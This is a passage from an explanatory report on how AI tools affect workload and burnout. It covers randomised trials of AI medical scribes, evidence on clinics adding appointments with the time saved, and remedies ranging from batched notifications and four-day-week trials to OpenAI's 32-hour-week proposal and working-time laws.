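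The randomised trials are more convincing. In the Wisconsin trial, participants completed 99.7% of the surveys, so dropouts cannot explain the result. The fall of 0.44 was more than half a standard deviation, and it did not fade during the trial. The share of participants with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% before they had the scribe to 35.4% with it.

The Wisconsin trial's other main outcome was professional fulfilment, meaning how rewarding people found their work. It rose by only 0.14 points, with a *p*-value of 0.04, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. That would usually count as statistically significant, but the trial had two main outcomes, so the researchers had decided in advance to require a *p*-value below 0.025 for each to reduce the risk of a false positive. The scribe made people less exhausted, but it's uncertain whether it made their work more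 rewarding.

The main outcome in the UCLA trial was time spent writing notes. Nabla reduced it by 9.5% compared with the control group, but DAX Copilot had no clear effect. Doctors with DAX Copilot nevertheless reported less exhaustion, which was a secondary outcome. The exhaustion result for Nabla could have been due to chance, although scores on a broader questionnaire about stress and working conditions improved with both scribes. Editing a draft may take as long as writing a note but require less effort, which would explain why doctors with DAX Copilot felt less exhausted without saving time. They may also have answered more positively because they knew they had the new tool and liked it or expected it to help. Trials can't easily rule this out because no one has found a way to give doctors a placebo scribe.

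Doctors at UCLA used the scribes in only about a third of visits. This would normally shrink the measured effect, since the comparison includes visits without a scribe. The low use may also mean that many doctors did not find the tools useful enough to switch on every time. Doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", so they still had to check the drafts.

Gong and colleagues combined the results of three before-and-after studies and found that AI scribes roughly halved the odds of burnout. If half of a group was burned out, that would reduce the share to about 32%. But they estimated that the effect in a new hospital could plausibly range from a very large reduction to a large increase, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Their review also overstates the amount of evidence by counting 1,430 people from the pilots at Mass General Brigham and Emory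 Healthcare, only about 320 of whom answered the first follow-up surveys.

Further trials are under way or have been published. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a July 2026 review, mentions another randomised trial, in which burnout fell as doctors tried two scribes in turn. All of this research covers only weeks or months, which is too short to show whether the relief lasts once using a scribe is routine.

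### Whether clinics filled the saved time with patients

A clinic could use the time saved by faster notes to add appointments, which might leave doctors as busy as before. So far, clinics seem to have done this only to a small extent. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in April 2026, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Using difference-in-differences, they found that a scribe saved 16 minutes of note-writing for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Total time in the health record fell by 13.4 minutes, which suggests that clinicians used some of the time saved for other tasks in the record, such as answering patients' messages.

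Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. For a clinician with 24 hours of appointments a week, the time saved is about 40 minutes. If a visit takes half an hour, the additional patients would take up about 15 of those minutes, more than a third of the time saved. Work outside scheduled hours did not clearly fall. The researchers didn't measure burnout, so they could not check whether clinicians who took on more patients benefited less.

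None of the five health systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied one of them, the University of California, San Francisco. They found that adopters saw 0.8 more patients a week and brought in about $3,000 more a year each, again without being required to see more patients. Doctors may have offered free slots to patients who needed them, much as the Berkeley employees took on extra tasks without being told to.

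In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers with stopwatches followed nine clinicians at a hospital in Singapore through 169 consultations. With a scribe, note-writing fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and the share of the consultation spent in eye contact rose from 70% to 77%. The total time per patient hardly changed, so the clinicians' days were no shorter, but they spent more of their time attending to patients, which many of them presumably prefer to writing notes.

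Hospitals may soon make this choice for doctors, because scribes cost money and more appointments are the easiest way to recover it. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a commentary by researchers at the American health organisation Kaiser Permanente, who warned that health systems "risk squandering the benefits" if they just convert the saved time into more visits. A hospital could test this warning by raising appointment targets for a random group of scribe users and comparing their exhaustion with that of the other users.

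### Removing a task or adding one

AI scribes have advantages that other AI tools lack. They take over a task that already existed, and each visit needs only one note, so a faster tool doesn't keep adding notes to write. Unlike engineers reviewing a colleague's AI-written code, doctors can also check a draft against their memory of a conversation that ended minutes ago.

Other medical AI tools have added to people's work. Gong and colleagues describe an AI system that warns emergency staff about possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Staff rated their workload at 43 out of 100 before they had the system and 57 afterwards. In a German hospital, radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI assistance and 15.7 minutes without it. Both tools gave people something new to look at, but they still had to make the same judgments as before. Neither study measured burnout,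 but both suggest that the effect of AI depends more on the task than on the profession.

BCG's survey found a similar contrast outside medicine between handing routine tasks to AI and overseeing it closely. This may partly explain why the surveys disagree. The heavy AI users in Upwork's survey may supervise AI much more than the frontline workers in UKG's, who might use it to find a rule in the company handbook or swap a shift.

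Control over the time AI saves probably matters too. The doctors in these studies could use the minutes to talk to a patient, see another one or go home slightly earlier. An office worker doesn't have that choice if a manager raises the target as soon as AI speeds up the work. Autonomy is one of the resources that protect against burnout in the job demands-resources model. This is a hypothesis, because no trial has compared people who control their saved time with people who don't.

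### Fear of losing the job

AI can also stress people who never use it, if they think it might replace them. In UKG's survey, 64% of frontline workers were concerned that AI might take their job, and 19% of those said the fear had worsened their mental health. That is about 12% of all the workers surveyed. Almost half were taking steps to "prove their worth", such as accepting extra projects, working long hours, skipping breaks or working while sick.

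The August 2026 reports attributed these same behaviours to AI tools. Taking the tools away would not help a worker who skips lunch to impress a manager, though that worker loses the same rest as one who skips it to write prompts. Dan Schawbel of Workplace Intelligence, UKG's partner in the study, warned that anxiety about AI could lead an overstretched workforce to work even longer hours.

Fear of job loss could also distort comparisons between AI users and non-users. A third of UKG's respondents feared losing their job if they did not learn to use AI. That fear may lead them to use AI heavily, in which case heavy users would report more strain even if the tools were harmless. Heavy users in Glean's survey were more likely to worry that AI could eliminate their role, which is consistent with this explanation. UKG, however, thinks fear makes some workers avoid AI, which would raise burnout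 among non-users instead. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing users and non-users who are equally worried about their jobs. UKG asked about AI use, burnout and fear, but its report does not analyze the three together.

Loss of purpose is harder to capture with a question about job security. Jordan describes an executive who wondered "why I bother going to work at all" as machines took over tasks that had defined the job. Jordan did not consider the executive burned out in the usual sense. But someone who feels this way for long could become detached from the job even without working extra hours, and detachment is one of the three dimensions of burnout.

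Job loss was probably a smaller worry for the doctors in the trials, because an AI scribe writes the note but does not treat the patient. It was a more realistic threat to the people who used to write their notes. As the AI scribe spread at the University of Wisconsin's health system, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes (people who take notes remotely) fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the saving at $4.4 million. The trial did not measure burnout among the scribes whose work the software replaced, only among the clinicians.

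## What employers and governments can do

Employers and governments can limit the extra work that AI tools bring in several ways, but each addresses only part of the problem. For example, batching an AI agent's messages can reduce task switching, but it will not stop a manager from raising targets. Most of the evidence comes from workplaces that used little or no AI.

| Remedy | What it could change | How well tested |
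|---|---|---|
| Pauses, batched AI output and focus time | Constant switching, lost breaks | Trials with email and phone notifications, apparently none with AI agents |
| Limits on open projects or clients | Task expansion | Experience of single companies |
| Time set aside for checking work | Unplanned review and correction | Apparently untested |
| Agreement on how to share saved time | Rising expectations | A few company cases |
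| Shorter week at full pay | Long hours, poor recovery | Large trials without random assignment |
| Legal limits on hours | Long hours | Long in force, but few tests with AI |
| Legal duties on workload | Too much work for the time available | In force in Sweden, effect on AI-related work unknown |

### The "AI practice"

Ranganathan and Ye advise companies to develop an "AI practice", a set of norms for how employees use AI, when they stop and how far their work should expand. They want companies to set these norms because they don't expect employees to regulate themselves successfully. This fits Ye's observation that people enjoyed taking on extra tasks and often noticed the strain only later.

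Under this advice, a team would delay a major decision until someone had given one argument against it and linked it explicitly to the organisation's goals. Teams would also save non-urgent AI output for natural breaks and protect periods of work from interruptions. The company would set aside time for check-ins and conversation, because people who work mostly with AI tools can end up working alone and hearing only one synthesised point of view.

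Ranganathan and Ye do not report testing these measures, and nobody else appears to have published a test of them. Ye presented them to Counts as examples of what organisations might do.

Batching emails and notifications has some support from older experiments. In *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (2015), Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn asked 124 adults to check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. They reported less stress in the restricted week. In a 2019 trial led by Nicholas Fitz, people who received phone notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and more in control than people who received them as usual. People who received no notifications felt more anxious, so blocking notifications completely may be worse than delaying them.

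Unlike an email, an AI agent may stop working until someone answers. If it finishes a task in ten minutes and its user checks only once an hour, it sits idle for 50 minutes. Ranganathan and Ye still expect teams to maintain their overall output. That is plausible where human attention is the bottleneck, as at Anthropic, where agents already spent about 80% of session time waiting for people. It is less likely where the agent's work needs little review.

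Check-ins with colleagues could help because social support is a resource in the job demands-resources model. But they take time, and people who already have too many meetings will benefit only if check-ins replace some of them.

None of these measures limits the number of tasks. An employee could pause before every decision and check AI output only twice a day, and still have twice as much work as before.

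### Limits on the amount of work

A team can limit how many projects it has open at once. In a stable process, the average time to finish a task follows a rule known as Little's law:

average completion time = open tasks / tasks finished per week.

Suppose a software team has ten changes open and finishes five a week, so a change takes two weeks on average. With AI, the team starts more work and soon has 30 changes open, but its reviewers can still finish only five a week, so a change now takes six weeks. Limiting the team to ten open changes would leave people with fewer half-finished tasks to remember, and it would not reduce output unless the reviewers could finish more than five a week.

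Brick Media, a social media agency in Florida, instead limits its social media managers to seven clients each and hires more people when they approach that limit, according to *A CEO gave his employees Fridays off* (Lin, 2026). Its staff grew from 15 at the end of 2022 to 25, and they work 36 hours over four days. Six people resigned in 2022, and none had resigned in 2026 by early November. Revenue grew by about 160% in three years, but profit margins stayed roughly flat because payroll grew too. The owner gave up the extra profit that heavier workloads might have brought. This is one small company with no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the limit contributed to the fall in resignations.

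Employers can also include time for checking AI output when they plan workloads. If an engineer spends eight hours a week reviewing colleagues' AI-written code, a manager who plans 40 hours of the engineer's own projects has planned a 48-hour week. To account for this time, a company would first have to record the informal requests for help that managers tend to overlook.

Appraisals that reward AI prompting can encourage employees to produce more AI output without giving them a reason to spend time checking their colleagues'. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 87% of British directors surveyed by monday.com, which sells work-management software, said they now consider AI prompting in staff appraisals.

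To keep expectations from absorbing all the saved time, an employer and its staff can agree how to share it before they introduce a tool. Take the accountant whose 40 weekly tasks shrink from an hour to 48 minutes each, which saves eight hours. If the firm and the accountant split the saving equally, the accountant works 36 hours and completes

36 / 0.8 = 45 tasks.

Employers could agree with staff to share the time that AI saves. For example, if a tool lets an accountant do five days' work in four, the accountant could work four and a half days a week, and the firm would still get 12.5% more output. Employees would also have less reason to hide the time they save. But both sides would have to agree on how much time the tool saves, and people estimate that badly.

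### OpenAI's proposal for a 32-hour week

OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas in April 2026. In a passage quoted by NDTV, the paper proposes incentives for employers and unions to run pilots of a 32-hour or four-day week without loss of pay. The pilots would be temporary and would "hold output and service levels constant". Employers would then turn the hours saved into a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers can build up, or both.

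Keeping output constant is the most important condition, because it prevents new tasks from filling the time saved. To do 40 hours' work in 32, people have to produce 25% more per hour, which the accountant would only just manage.

The proposal is less firm than headlines about a four-day week suggest. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the newsletter that introduced the paper, lists shorter hours as one possible "efficiency dividend" alongside higher pay and better benefits, so an employer could follow the proposal without cutting hours. According to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*, the paper also links better benefits to a time when "routine workload declines and operating costs fall". If workers fill the saved time with new tasks, as they did in the Berkeley study, their workload may never fall enough for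 them to receive those benefits.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 for work on them. By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible recipients. Fortune (2026) reported that many readers questioned OpenAI's motives and that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI benefits if the public sees AI as a route to more leisure, which is a reason to doubt how hard it will push for shorter hours, but this doesn't affect whether a 32-hour week would work.

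### What the four-day-week trials found

Wen Fan and Juliet Schor of Boston College and their colleagues published the largest study of the four-day week in July 2025. It covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Each organisation spent about eight weeks reorganising its work, for example by cutting unnecessary meetings, and then shortened hours for six months without reducing pay. Employees answered the same questions before and after.

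*What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, a detailed summary by the scheduling software company Soon, reports that average burnout in the trial group fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. It hardly changed, from 2.90 to 2.94, among 285 employees at 12 American companies that had shown interest but not taken part. The trial group's improvement was still present after 12 months, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain it.

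Most people did not get a full day off. Organisations aimed to cut hours by 20%, but the average week fell by about 13%, from 39.2 hours to 34.0. People whose week was shortened by eight hours or more had burnout scores about 0.27 points better than people whose hours did not fall, while those whose week was shortened by one to four hours had scores 0.10 points better. But companies that cut hours more did not get clearly better results than companies that cut them less, so some of the benefit may have come from reorganising the work, which an employer can do without shortening the week.

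The main weakness is that the organisations volunteered through a group that campaigns for shorter hours. Employers who volunteer may already treat their staff well or have more unnecessary meetings to cut. Employees also knew that favourable answers might help them keep their day off. Fan and colleagues think they probably overestimated the effect and call for randomised trials. They did not measure output, although more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week.

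World Economic Forum's *The world's biggest trial of the four day work week* (2023) reports that 71% of employees in a 2022 British pilot had less burnout. Fan and colleagues' data include that pilot, so this result doesn't independently confirm theirs. Left Foot Forward (2025) reports on a later, separate British pilot with 17 organisations and more than 1,000 employees, 62% of whom experienced less burnout, but a foundation that promotes the four-day week organised it.

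Antti Kauhanen, an economist at the Finnish research institute Etla, objects in *Nelipäiväinen työviikko* that widely reported studies of the four-day week from Iceland and Britain came from organisations that campaign for it. Kauhanen adds that the studies had no comparison group, so a change in the economy could explain their results. Ten days later, Fan and colleagues published their study, which meets part of the objection because it has a comparison group, though not a randomly assigned one.

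Some employers have gone back to five days. Magyar Telekom, a Hungarian telephone company, ended an 18-month trial with 300 employees after early benefits faded and people became less efficient, according to Fortune (2024). The chief executive of Trio Media, a British marketing agency, noticed less effort from staff once the shorter week was permanent, according to NYSSCPA (2024). The same article reports that a follow-up survey at 47 of the organisations in the 2022 pilot found that the reductions in burnout had lasted.

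### Shorter weeks that depend on AI

Very few employers have explicitly tied shorter hours to AI. One is Convictional, a software startup with 12 employees, which moved to a 32-hour week at full pay because AI had made its staff faster. Its chief executive told Axios that AI speeds up writing code but not everything else, and that people need rest to think creatively. The article, *The four-day workweek gets a new booster*, appeared in the same month as the change, too early to show whether staff could fit their work into four days.

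South Korea's government has a larger programme to support small and medium-sized companies that reduce working hours. In the first year, 347 workplaces joined, against a target of 220 (김, 2026, *노동시간 단축 지원에 347곳 참여…정부, 내년엔 야간노동도 지원*). About one in four cut the working week by at least four hours without cutting pay (김, 2026, *정부 지원 '근로시간 단축' 4곳 중 1곳은 임금 안 깎는 주4.5일제*).

헤럴드경제's *직장인들 꿈꾸는 ‘주 4.5일제’ 도입했더니 벌어진 일* (2026) describes three participating companies, where measures included an early finish on Fridays, fewer meetings and generative AI. It reports a 15% rise in productivity per hour and a monthly report that took four days to prepare instead of 14. If a week falls from 40 hours to 36, a 15% rise is more than enough to maintain output, since

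36 × 1.15 = 41.4,

the equivalent of 41.4 hours at the old pace. But the foundation that released the cases had reason to choose successful ones, and the companies cut meetings and adopted AI at the same time. The result shows that a shorter week and AI can go together, but not how much AI contributed.

*Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (Sataua, 2026) reports Schor's estimate that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million American workers, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within ten years. The estimate covers what the gains could make possible, and employers may not use them to shorten the week.

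### Legal limits on working hours

American federal law sets no maximum working week for adults. It requires overtime pay after 40 hours, but many salaried professionals, who are among the people most likely to use AI at work, do not qualify. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill that would lower the overtime threshold to 32 hours over four years. Sataua reports that it would also require overtime pay after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12. The bill would cover only workers who already qualify for overtime, so it would not help salaried professionals who are exempt. A few weeks earlier, Schawbel (2026) had written in *AI will not give you Fridays off* that a federal law on a four-day week was unlikely in the near future.

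The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average week to 48 hours, including overtime, usually over a period of up to four months. Because the limit is an average, it permits some very long weeks. Someone who worked three 90-hour weeks and 14 weeks of 39 hours would average exactly 48. The directive's rest rules are stricter in this case. They require 11 hours off in every 24 and normally a free day each week, so a week with its free day can contain at most

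6 × 13 = 78 hours of work.

EU member states can exempt managers and others who control their own time from the 48-hour limit. Britain kept the limit after leaving the EU, but an adult worker can opt out in writing and cancel this later. The opt-out lets people work more if they want to, but it weakens the protection where employees compete for promotion, because someone who refuses to sign may look less committed.

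Rights to disconnect address evening work more directly. Since 2017, larger French companies have had to negotiate with employee representatives over when staff can ignore work messages, or write a policy if they cannot agree. Australian employees have had the right since 2024 to refuse contact outside working hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. These rules are much better suited to limiting a manager's 9 p.m. emails than to stopping an employee from sending a new idea to a chatbot at that hour. Employers could reduce this second kind of work by holding back AI agents' notifications until morning, though employees could still open the tool themselves.

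### Shorter hours and faster work

Limiting hours does not reduce the number of tasks. If someone has 40 hours of work to do in 32 and AI saves only 10% of the time, the work still takes 36 hours. The person must then work about 12% faster, skip breaks or work unrecorded hours. A four-day week may also not reduce hours. *Alternative work arrangements* describes a 2022 Belgian reform that lets employees work their usual 38 hours in four days of nine and a half hours.

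In early American and Irish pilots, 52% of employees thought their pace of work had increased, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. Perceived job demands also rose slightly in Fan and colleagues' study, from 3.51 to 3.59, but burnout fell. For most people in that trial, the benefit of more rest was apparently greater than the strain of a somewhat faster pace.

Shorter hours may not help everyone. In August 2026 the cleaners of Busan's subway moved from a six-day, 45-hour week to five days and 40 hours without a cut in monthly pay, after their employer installed wet vacuum cleaners at all 109 stations. The Korea Times' *From 6 days to 5* (2026) reports that cleaners valued the extra day for housework and family trips, but they and their union also complained of fatigue and too few staff. A scoping review, *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced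 working hours*, found improvements in mental health in nine of 11 studies and no significant harm in any, but one study reported slightly worse perceived health among manual workers.

### Workload rules and union agreements

Sweden regulates workload as well as hours. Since 2016, employers have had to make sure that the tasks they assign do not lead to an unhealthy workload, and the Swedish Work Environment Authority kept this requirement in its new rulebook in 2025. The rules define an unhealthy workload as demands that exceed a person's resources for more than a short time, much as in the job demands-resources model. Employers must also make sure that employees know what results are expected of them, which tasks to put first when there isn't time for all of them, and whom to ask for help.

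At the Berkeley company, such rules would have given an engineer grounds to ask which projects to drop to make time for reviewing the designers' code. The rules also apply when total hours have not changed. However, the employer has to notice the overload, which is harder when employees take on the work voluntarily and enjoy it. No one seems to have studied how well the Swedish rules limit workload from AI.

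The best-known union agreements on AI deal more with jobs, pay and credit than with workload. Las Vegas hotel workers won advance notice of new technology and severance pay if it eliminated their jobs. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract barred Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI software, but that clause does not protect someone who uses AI willingly and then faces a higher target.

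A union could bargain over that target, for instance by requiring an employer that introduces a tool to negotiate before raising quotas. German works councils, which represent a company's employees, already have a say over technical systems that can monitor performance. Collective agreements can also shorten hours for a whole industry. Schawbel writes that 86% of Iceland's workforce now have shorter hours or the right to them. Unions negotiated much of this change, although the reductions were often far smaller than a day a week.

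### Objections to the remedies

Employers worry that limits will make them less competitive. If pay stays the same and the week falls from 40 hours to 32, each hour costs 25% more. If output per hour rises by only 10%, labour cost per unit rises by

1.25 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ 14%.

A national law applies to a company's domestic rivals but not to its foreign ones. South Korea's government subsidises shorter hours but is considering looser labour rules for its large semiconductor and AI projects (Yi, 2026, *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash*). Companies there want more flexibility, and unions fear that the exceptions will become normal. The cost argument against shorter hours is strongest for companies that compete with foreign rivals on speed. It is weaker for a local accounting firm, and weaker still if tired employees make expensive mistakes.

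Some employees also want to do more. Many in the Berkeley study liked their new abilities, and a strict limit on tasks could take away what they valued most. The workforce management company Safeguard Global had a related problem with its four-day week. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) reports that some employees worked longer days from Monday to Thursday and burned out, others secretly worked Fridays, and some who kept to four days felt they were falling behind. The company now lets its roughly 1,000 employees choose their hours and judges each on three results suited to their role, such as customer satisfaction.

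Judging employees by results gives them more control, which may protect them from burnout, but it removes the limit on hours. A customer service employee who needs 50 hours to reach the expected results will look just as successful as one who needs 35. The company would see the difference only if it also asked about hours and exhaustion.

Knowledge work is hard to measure, which complicates any agreement to hold output constant. An accountant's tax returns are fairly similar, but one software change can take ten minutes and another a month. A company that counts changes will get more of them, as the company He and colleagues studied did, without knowing how much more useful its product has become. Closer monitoring would give better records of working time, but employers can use the same records to raise targets. An agreement on saved time would therefore also have to settle who can see the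 data and how they may use it.
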